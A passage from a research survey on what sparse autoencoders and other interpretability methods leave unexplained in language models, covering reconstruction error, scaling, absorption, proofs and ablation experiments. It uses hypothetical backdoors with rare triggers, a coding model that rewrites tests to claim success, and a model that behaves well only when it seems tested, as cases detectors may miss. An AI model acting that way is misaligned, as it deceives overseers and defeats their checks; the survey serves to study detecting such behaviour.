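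In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to an MLP. Their networks add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what enters and leaves the MLP, but could check what happens in between only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds up these areas to approximate an integral. This let them bound the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers, in time proportional to the number of parameters. They argue that treating such layers as black boxes leaves many parameters free to vary, which weakens guarantees and makes anomalous behaviour harder to detect.

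### Flagging outputs that have an unusual cause

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could get around the noise problem by replacing proofs with heuristic arguments about what typically happens. Their funder, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), has developed this idea. A heuristic argument presumes that quantities are independent unless somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. If 100 errors of size 0.1 all have the same sign, they add up to 10, and a proof has to allow for that. If their signs are independent, the total is typically about 1. A heuristic argument would use the smaller figure until somebody pointed out a connection between the errors.

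ARC hopes to use such arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would collect inputs on which they trust the model's behaviour, and a program would look for an explanation of that behaviour in terms of the model's internal computation. The program would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's output on each new input, and flag the input if it doesn't. People would only have to investigate the flagged inputs, so the explanation could be far too long for anyone to read.

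Suppose a coding model reports that its program passes all the tests. On the trusted examples, it reports this because the program works, but on a new task it might do so because it has rewritten the tests. A good detector would flag the second report even if it matched the first word for word.

This still requires a good explanation, but people don't have to understand it. If the explanation leaves a large part of the model unconstrained, a harmful computation can occur there without looking unusual. The trusted examples also have to be trustworthy, because if the model rewrote tests in some of them, rewriting tests would count as normal behaviour. Harmless behaviour on new tasks may also have unusual causes, and a detector that flags all of it would be of little use. The presumption of independence can fail when inputs change, and an attacker may choose inputs for which it fails.

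Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test run before release can find certain planted behaviours in some kinds of network, even with full access to the weights. An anomaly detector has one advantage over such tests because it runs while the model is in use and can examine the input that triggers the behaviour.

### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose looking for a level of description at which the noise provably stops mattering. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without following each molecule. Renormalisation is a general framework for finding such descriptions. Physicists average out the finest detail, adjust the remaining quantities to make up for what they removed, and repeat at coarser and coarser scales. They call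 a quantity relevant if its influence grows as they do this, and irrelevant if its influence shrinks.

The programme, published in February 2026, aims for a similar result about neural networks. It would show that, given a coarse description of the network, no change confined to the irrelevant directions, even a rare and catastrophic one, could move a chosen output by more than a stated amount. If that output measured some dangerous behaviour, developers could ignore the fine detail for that purpose without explaining it.

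This relies on the strong assumption that fine features have little further effect once the coarse ones are fixed, which Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales. In physics it often holds because particles interact mostly with their neighbours. In a language model, it is unclear what counts as a neighbour, which might be a nearby word, a text with a similar meaning or a similar activation. It is also unclear how to order features from coarse to fine. One option is to use the length of text over which a feature stays stable, since a topic may last for pages while a grammatical role lasts for a word. Another is to use how much of the variation in the activations a direction accounts for.

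This research programme has so far produced no theorem about language models and no measurements of its own. Greenspan and colleagues propose to start with a toy model of how features combine across scales, then build a general tool that could do better than SAEs. Researchers could test a proposed cut-off by disturbing the directions below it and checking whether the chosen outputs change by more than the tolerance. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and accept that worst-case guarantees may weaken in real systems. They think a probabilistic guarantee is more achievable than a strict limit.

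Physicists call some quantities "dangerously irrelevant" because they shrink as the description gets coarser but still affect the large-scale behaviour. This matters for safety because a backdoor could be similar, accounting for almost none of the variation in ordinary text but controlling the output when its trigger appears. The analogy with physics is weakest for the mechanisms that safety researchers most want to rule out, because training can give a network a rare feature that controls what it does, whereas no single molecule controls the pressure of a gas.

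### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer something less ambitious that works on real language models today. Their framework, from June 2026, replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's version and runs the rest of the model as usual. It then uses this patched model to put an upper limit on the original model's average loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, here in bits per token, and lower is better. With high probability over the choice of test passages,

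L ≤ P + G + Δη + s

where

- L is the original model's average loss on text of the same kind;
- P is the measured loss of the patched model, using only latents that appeared in an earlier calibration sample;
- G is the average gap, ignoring sign, between the losses of the original model and the patched model with all its latents available;
- η is the share of test passages that need a latent missing from the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Meta's Llama-3-8B;
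- s is an allowance for the limited number of test passages.

The theorem assumes that the model and the SAE are fixed in advance and that the test passages are independent random samples from the kind of text the theorem covers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal averaged every prediction with a uniform guess so that no single mistake could make the loss infinite.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 passages of web text, the terms are roughly 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75, which gives a limit of about 7.9 bits. The original model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 16.97 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it beats uniform guessing, which is a very weak standard. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 would still fail it however many test passages were used. At layer 4, P and G alone add up to about 26 bits, and the patched model's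 top prediction for the next token matches the original's less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30.

The early layers do worse because their SAEs are less accurate and the layers that follow amplify the errors more. This amplification is the same compounding that weakens proofs, here measured in a working model. The results for GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, vary far less with depth. Some of the damage in Llama may also come from the test itself, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents in every SAE, including SAEs that weren't trained that way.

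G is the term in the certificate that is most informative about the unexplained part, because it measures how much removing the reconstruction error changes the model's predictions. But G is an average over ordinary text, so rare mechanisms barely affect it, just as they barely affect unexplained variance. A backdoor that acts on one passage in a million can add at most 17 millionths of a bit to G. The certificate therefore supports a claim about predictive accuracy but provides almost no information about rare behaviour. It also doesn't cover whether the latents are labelled correctly, a question Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave aside.

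### The proxy problem

Barez and colleagues use "proxy fidelity problem" to mean that an interpretable stand-in for a model, such as an SAE, may lack a mechanism that the model has. Even a perfect match on every tested input would not rule this out, because two networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms. Suppose a model checks whether it is being tested, but the result doesn't affect its answers to ordinary questions. A stand-in without that check could match every one of those answers, and an auditor who studied only the stand-in would not discover the check.

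The way SAEs are trained gives a reason to expect their latents to differ from the model's features. Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an optimal dictionary of the original SAE type, no latent is active only when some other latent is also active. A model might well have one feature for text in the encoding base64 and another for digits within that text. The SAE's objective prevents an optimal dictionary from keeping both, so it splits the broad feature into narrower ones. The absence of a general base64 latent therefore doesn't show whether the model has the general feature. Dorrell also found that real SAEs met the conditions for optimality on their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them on data less like it.

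Barez and colleagues recommend testing a stand-in by intervening on its internals as well as comparing its outputs. Researchers can run the model on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the same swap in the stand-in has the same effect. This catches some stand-ins that reach the right answer through a different computation from the model's, but only on the inputs and swaps researchers try. Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a theorem that limits how far a stand-in's internal computation can differ from the model's, given how well it reconstructs the activations. Researchers could learn much more about hidden mechanisms from such a theorem than from a limit on average loss.

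### Several explanations for the same evidence

Studying the model directly doesn't fully solve the problem, because several mechanisms may fit everything researchers have observed. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. A toy network from Hadad and colleagues shows how bad it can get. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and six components:

A = x₂, B = x₁, C = x₁, D = x₁ ⊕ x₂, E = x₁ ⊕ x₂, F = 0

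where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. The network combines all six with ⊕, and the output is always x₂.

Component A alone gives the correct output on every input. B and D together, without the rest, also do this because x₁ cancels out. These two circuits are both perfectly faithful but share no components. Even complete data about the network's behaviour doesn't show which one is the real mechanism. Ablation doesn't either, since removing any one of A, B, C, D or E from the full network changes the output on some inputs.

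Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. If ablating a component makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, the component affects refusal on the prompts tested, but the model may have other refusal mechanisms, and this one may fail against a new kind of attack. Citing Méloux and colleagues (2025) among others, Joshi and colleagues warn that without a precise target, researchers using even well-designed measures may accept structure that is no better than a random baseline.

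They compare the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, so a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses harmful requests only when it seems to be under test" fit the same results on every prompt that looks like a test. To distinguish them, researchers need either a prompt that doesn't look like a test, or an internal measurement that differs between the two cases.

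Researchers have twice revised their explanation of networks trained on group operations. In one version of the task, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and combine the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and argued that it uses cosets, which are families of related rearrangements.

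In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices do appear, but they act by shuffling a small fixed set of learned vectors. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

Wu and colleagues then used compact proofs to compare the explanations. They wrote a verifier that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though a wrong explanation can make it weak. With the new explanation, the verifier ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. With the earlier explanations alone, they could not get a useful guarantee for any network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact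 proofs for grading any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

That is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, though it doesn't rule out another equally good explanation. For the other 55% of the networks, the guarantee fell short of 95%. Those networks may work differently from the explanation, or the explanation may be right and the proof may overestimate the effect of small deviations from it.

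## Measurements of how much stays unexplained

Researchers usually report what an SAE misses as a share of the variance in the activations, but the missed part can account for a much larger or smaller share of the model's behaviour. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary covers only the first number. The SAE reconstructs the activation as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1), which is 10% of the activation's squared length. A later layer then takes a weighted sum of the two numbers. If the weights are (0.1, 2), the sum is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, and about 87% of it comes from the error. If they are (2, 0.1), the sum is 6 + 0.1 = 6.1, and under 2% comes from the error.

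Unexplained variance is 10% in both cases, because it depends only on the activation and its reconstruction. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) make the same point about their Gemma 3 SAEs, which Google DeepMind (2025) released that December. Unexplained variance is still useful for finding out whether the gap closes as dictionaries grow, and what the gap consists of.

### Larger dictionaries

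The first sign of a limit came from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4, taken five sixths of the way through the model. For n latents, of which k are active on each token, they fitted this formula for the unexplained share L:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

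The first term shrinks as the number of latents, n, grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With k = 64, the second term is about 19% of the variance. The first is about 13% for a million latents, 7% for 16 million (the largest dictionary trained), and 3% for a billion. By this formula, even a billion latents would leave about 22% of the variance unexplained.

Gao and colleagues were unsure whether there would be a constant term, but including one substantially improved the fit. They suggested that activations may contain some unstructured noise. The constant can't hold for arbitrarily large SAEs, because an SAE with unlimited latents could have a separate one for every possible activation. Its error would be zero, but its latents would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

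The gap can look large or small depending on the metric. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent sparse autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On the usual metric, the same reconstructions scored 98.2%. That metric compares the harm to the model's predictions with the harm from setting the whole activation to zero, which is so great that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

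In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published a month earlier, Anthropic's researchers had examined which concepts were missing. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. About 65% of these never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million live ones. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features seems to include the dead latents. Without them, the dictionary contained closer to 1% than 3% of the billion features he guessed exist.

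"Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. The paper also checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that concepts appearing more often in the text were more likely to have their own latent. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. According to the paper, the features found were probably orders of magnitude short of the full set, and finding the rest with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model did.

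A dictionary can represent a concept without having a latent specifically for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But the link with frequency makes rare triggers harder to find. A dictionary of this size is likely to have latents for lying, which people often write about, but unlikely to have one for a rare phrase that triggers a particular backdoor.

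The researchers thought the more interesting question for safety was when the relevant features become active, for example during a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). One limitation was that their SAEs were not trained on any text in the chat format that the released model uses. More encouragingly, the features responded to images of the concepts they represent, even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

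### What the error consists of

Engels and colleagues studied the error itself, using published SAEs for three open models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B ("B" means billion parameters). They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

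A weighted sum of the numbers in a model's activation accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction error, so an SAE's failures follow a pattern. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues next predicted the error vector from the activation x, using a single matrix B for all activations, so that ε(x) ≈ Bx. In the (3, 1) example this would work perfectly, because the error is always the second number and a matrix can pick that out. An SAE that has no latent for some direction leaves this kind of error. In the real models, the prediction accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part, Bx, linear error, and the rest, ε(x) − Bx, nonlinear error.

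Engels and colleagues found that, at the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less linear error but almost the same nonlinear error when the number of active latents was held fixed. For example, if a larger SAE reduced the unexplained variance from 30% to 20%, linear error might fall from 15% to 5% while nonlinear error stayed at 15%. The pattern held over multiple orders of magnitude in dictionary size. At four other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

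For safety, it matters whether nonlinear error reflects something in the model that SAEs can't represent or a flaw in the SAEs themselves. Engels and colleagues tested this by using an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and running them through the SAE again. They added random noise either to these activations, to simulate structure too dense for a few latents to capture, or to the new reconstructions, to simulate the SAE's own errors. Nonlinear error correlated strongly with the noise added to the reconstructions (0.90) and only weakly with the noise added to the activations (0.14).

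This suggests that nonlinear error is mostly distortion, such as an SAE giving a known feature the wrong strength, rather than undiscovered features. That would partly reassure an auditor. But the method did not work on artificial data built from random directions, so the conclusion depends on how closely the first kind of artificial data resembles real activations. Tests on real errors showed a smaller difference. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error, the SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

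Both kinds of error affect the model's predictions. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added back one kind at a time to the SAE's version of the activation and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. Each kind restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have restored slightly more. An error's size was therefore a fairly good predictor of its average effect on ordinary text, but it could still be a poor predictor for a particular output, as in the example with two numbers.

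Attempts to reduce nonlinear error had limited success. A slower, more careful search for the best latents to activate cut total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAE outputs from the parts of the model just before layer 20 helped more, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. Letting more latents be active on each token also reduces nonlinear error, but makes the description of every token longer.

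If these trends continue, larger dictionaries will capture more of the missing features, but the total error will level off above zero. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs need other improvements in addition to greater size.

### Features that are not single directions

Each latent contributes one direction, so an SAE has trouble with features that aren't single directions. For example, models can represent cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular features in two open models, Llama and Mistral.

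If an SAE can activate only one latent at a time, representing a circular feature with 12 evenly spaced latents leaves about 2% of the variance unexplained, and using 24 leaves about 0.6%. The error keeps falling, but the dictionary now has 24 entries for one feature, and no single entry shows that together they form a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a circle can slightly lower their loss by covering it with more latents. Each latent used on the circle leaves one fewer for rare features, so a larger dictionary may capture fewer of the features a smaller one missed than its size suggests.

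Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for signs of such shapes in 844 published SAEs, which cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They fitted a separate scaling formula at each layer and compared the curvature of the activations with how quickly the error fell. In the 9B model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers. It also gave better predictions than depth-based formulas for blocks of layers left out of the fit.

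Curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also made 150 artificial shapes to vary the two separately. SAEs reconstructed the flat shapes almost perfectly. Shapes with more dimensions needed more latents for the same improvement, and more curved shapes had more error left at the largest dictionary size.

Curvature could therefore explain at least part of the constant in Gao and colleagues' formula. The direct evidence from language models is limited, because only six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate a constant. Among those six layers, the constant was higher where the activations were more curved and had more dimensions. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the constant would disappear with unlimited latents.

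Some features may not fit into any small set of directions. Engels and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found "onion-like" features of this kind in small recurrent networks, an older design than the one language models use. It is unclear whether large language models have them, and McDougall and colleagues list the search for truly nonlinear features as an open problem.

### Low error and misleading latents

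As in the pentagon example, an SAE can reconstruct an activation exactly and still misdescribe it. One cause is feature absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over part of a broader one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity objective rewards this. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are two features at right angles, both present at strength 1. Two separate latents reproduce them exactly with scores that add up to 2, but a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions does so with a score of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training favours the single latent because it gives a sparser description, so the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

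*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), describes how an SAE latent might work on 95% of the words it should cover and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Similarly, a latent labelled "deception" could respond to lies in general but miss forged test results because a narrower latent responds to them instead.

SAEs trained from different random starting points, or seeds, can learn very different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. They recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

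Later work makes this disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. A latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but many reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. These unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable latents did, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for how rarely they are active.

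The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to divide that region differently. Little information is lost, but an auditor who reads those latents one by one is relying on a partly arbitrary division of the region.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the latents that seem to matter most were less likely than others to reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in the other SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

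They trace this to massive activations, enormous values that many language models produce at a few token positions. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of latents whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these latents breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the latent can look crucial even if it matches no important feature of the model. Only about 1% of latents behave this way, so the result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents usually matter little.

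The same direction can make unexplained variance look far too low. If w is the share of the variance along it, then

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where U is the total unexplained share, U₁ is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and U₂ is the unexplained share everywhere else. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989 and U₁ is close to zero. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96% of the variance in total, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they compared, that figure ranged from 12% to 33%.

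Delisle and Tan address the problem by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the models with the problem, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match in another run. Error outside the dominant direction fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

Excluding the dominant direction from the measurement typically raises the unexplained share by 2% to 5% of its value for the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs that Engels and colleagues used, so their results should largely stand. It roughly doubles the share for Gemma Scope 2.

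McDougall and colleagues found that latents active on a large share of text were slightly harder to interpret, and they could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens by adding a penalty during training. The penalty makes a dictionary easier to read but may not make it more accurate. If the model has features that are active most of the time, an SAE trained this way must split them among rarer latents or leave them in the error. Delisle and Tan cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Dense SAE latents are features, not bugs* that frequent latents reflect real structure in the model.

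### No list of true features

Researchers have no list of the features a language model really uses, so they cannot check a dictionary against one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the SAE's training objective as only a proxy for interpretability and reports no clear way to decide how much error to accept for a shorter description. More than a year later, McDougall and colleagues wrote that researchers still did not agree on how to measure an SAE's quality. Lower error is not a safe substitute for an agreed measure. According to Delisle and Tan, *SAEBench* found that a better trade-off between error and sparsity did not reliably improve an SAE's ability to detect concepts or keep them separate.

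Sensible labels also don't show that an SAE has captured what a model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on untrained language models with random weights and still got latents with plausible explanations.

Board games are a partial exception, because people know the position on the board. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in a small model trained on the game Othello. Even in a game, researchers can look for the wrong features. They had first expected the Othello model to represent whether black or white had a piece on a square, but it represented whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent.

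Measuring unexplained variance at one layer also misses much of the model's computation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that many features are spread over several layers, so an SAE trained at one layer can't fully capture a feature that later layers partly represent.

Even with a complete list of a model's features, the amount of unexplained variance would not measure how dangerous the missing features are. Suppose two models each have 20% of their variance unexplained. In one, the missing features are names of villages and fragments of spelling, while in the other they also include the trigger for a backdoor. Adding latents for the villages might halve the second model's unexplained variance without helping anyone find the trigger. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure how much SAEs miss, and how much the missing features matter in practice.

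## Intervention experiments on the unexplained part

Most experiments that remove the unexplained part of a model test it on grammar or simple facts, where researchers know the right answer and can measure how much more likely the model is to give it than a wrong one. The removal often does severe damage, so the claim that the unexplained part affects the model's behavior is well supported. There is less agreement about whether the damage comes from losing mechanisms that SAEs miss or from distortions that SAEs introduce.

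### Removing error nodes

To ablate an error node, a researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer and replaces the activation there before letting the model continue. Zero ablation replaces it with x̂, the SAE's reconstruction. Mean ablation replaces it with x̂ plus the average error at that position over many similar prompts. The average keeps whatever the prompts have in common, such as the third word always being a noun, so mean ablation removes only the part of the error that varies between them.

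The faithfulness score expresses the result as a share of the original behaviour. For the prompt "The girls that the assistants hate", the behaviour is the model's preference for a plural verb over a singular one. Suppose this preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the empty circuit (where every component is set to its average), and 1.2 when only the error nodes are set to their averages. Faithfulness is measured relative to the empty circuit, so it is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. The model has lost 80% of the behaviour, even though the researcher removed none of the latents.

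When Marks and colleagues allowed error nodes in their circuits, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to subjects, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted both models, and even large circuits could no longer reach full performance. The residual stream is the running total to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. Removing the errors in the outputs of individual blocks did less harm, which makes sense because each output is only one addition to that total.

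The node counts make these circuits look a little simpler than they are, because an error node counts as one node but is a list of numbers that could contain many features. Marks and colleagues accept that an error node can't be fairly compared with a single neuron.

The reverse experiment removed a few latents and left every error in place, and the models lost the ability completely. The models therefore need both the latents and the errors, at least for this kind of grammar, and the errors don't provide an independent way of doing the task.

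In 2025 other researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and looked at individual prompts. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but a few extreme scores distorted the mean. The faithfulness formula divides by the difference between the full model's score and the empty circuit's score, which is tiny when the model has no clear preference. If those two scores are 0.6 and 0.5, a circuit that scores 0.9 has a faithfulness of 4. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident of the right verb, the mean fell to 0.526.

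The remaining scores fell into two groups, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the other half. Hardly any prompts scored near the mean of 0.526. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness by averaging before dividing, which avoids the extreme scores but would still hide a split like this one.

A small circuit built from average effects can fail on some prompts because it leaves out the latent that matters most for them. In a spelling task, researchers asked a Gemma model for the first letter of words beginning with E. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two latents mattered about ten times as much as any other. But on about 20% of the prompts, a different latent mattered most, and its direction was usually almost unrelated to those of the main two.

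### Restoring the latents that errors feed

The researchers who repeated the Gemma-2-2B experiment also traced how ablating the errors affected later layers. They mean-ablated the residual-stream errors at the last word before the verb, in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then reset selected latents in later layers to their values in the unablated model. If the errors matter only because the model uses them to compute those latents, this should restore the behaviour.

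Restoring about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. With zero ablation and 100 restored latents, it reached 1.0. The researchers had guessed that restoring one latent at layer 18, which represents a plural subject, would be enough, but it wasn't.

Most of the errors' effect later passed through latents that people can label, which is fairly good news for an auditor. Someone monitoring layer 18 would have seen whether the model had identified the subject as plural, but not how it worked that out, because the errors concealed those steps.

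The experiment can't show what the errors contain, however. Once somebody writes the right values into layer 18, the later layers will use them no matter how the model normally produces them. The researchers considered three explanations:

- The model may build the feature gradually over several layers, an idea called cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one layer would then find only an unfinished piece, and might leave it in the error.
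- The errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. But then about twelve SAEs in a row must have missed them, on one of the most common tasks in English.
- The errors may contain older, partly redundant versions of features that the model learned early in training and never discarded. But removing them seems to do too much damage for a leftover.

They leaned towards the first and tried to test it by training a single dictionary on many layers at once. The dictionary wasn't useful because too many of its latents never became active.

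They also trained linear probes on the error alone, to see whether it held information that was hard to find elsewhere. At first these probes beat probes trained on the whole activation, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers trained both kinds properly. A lasting advantage would have been strange, because the whole activation includes the error. For the same reason, a probe on the activation can detect a concept that the SAE has left out entirely, as long as somebody thinks to look for it.

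### Self-repair

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for its removal. This is called self-repair, or by some researchers the Hydra effect. Suppose component A adds 3 to the model's preference for the right answer, and component B adds nothing while A is working but 2.5 when A is missing. Removing A lowers the preference by only 0.5, and removing B alone changes nothing. Only removing both lowers it by the full 3.

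In Gemma-2-2B, removing the errors from a few neighbouring layers usually did only moderate damage, whereas removing them from layers 11 to 18 together cut faithfulness to about 0.3. The difference could be due to self-repair or just to removing more errors at once. Removing labelled latents over equally wide ranges did less harm, even when those latents had a larger total estimated effect. The researchers thought the measurements were too noisy to conclude that errors behave fundamentally differently from latents.

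When researchers ablate one component, others may compensate for its loss. Because of this self-repair, a search can miss a mechanism, so finding nothing is less reassuring. Ablating 1,000 nodes one at a time takes 1,000 tests, but testing every pair takes another 499,500, and even those may miss a mechanism with more than one backup. Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. It may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, and some of the damage may come from that unusual state rather than from losing anything useful.

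### Replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLP blocks at once with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. They call the resulting model a replacement model.

For a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the model on half of such prompts is a poor basis for claims about what the model will do. They disagree partly because each layer's errors feed into the next layer. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model left a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7%.

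To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, and insert that difference into the stand-in model as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The adjusted stand-in reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders missed, so an exact match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

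Two scores measure how much of the attribution graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits, is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents or prompt tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If every node gets 80% of its input from latents or prompt tokens and each path has three steps, the completeness score is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

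For one example prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from separate transcoders at each layer scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement. The two graphs account for nearly the same share of each step, but the second has longer paths, so more of them end at an error node before reaching the prompt.

Shorter paths can also leave out part of the model's computation. On a puzzle about countries and capitals, the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced this to a single early step. If the original model does have this mutual strengthening, the cross-layer graph omits it without any increase in error.

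Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing latents and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the directions of its effects in the stand-in and the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Over more layers the effects became less similar, and their size in the stand-in could be badly wrong. In their case studies, they usually changed several latents together and reported results for the layer where the effect was largest. They describe this validation as very coarse.

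Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since repeated the method on smaller open models, in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They reproduced many of the original findings, but in many cases error nodes were so common that they hid the important circuits. One attempted remedy was to train the transcoders to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. In GPT-2, this cut the gap between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure. Yet the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the model's predictions more closely did not explain more of its behaviour.

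### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

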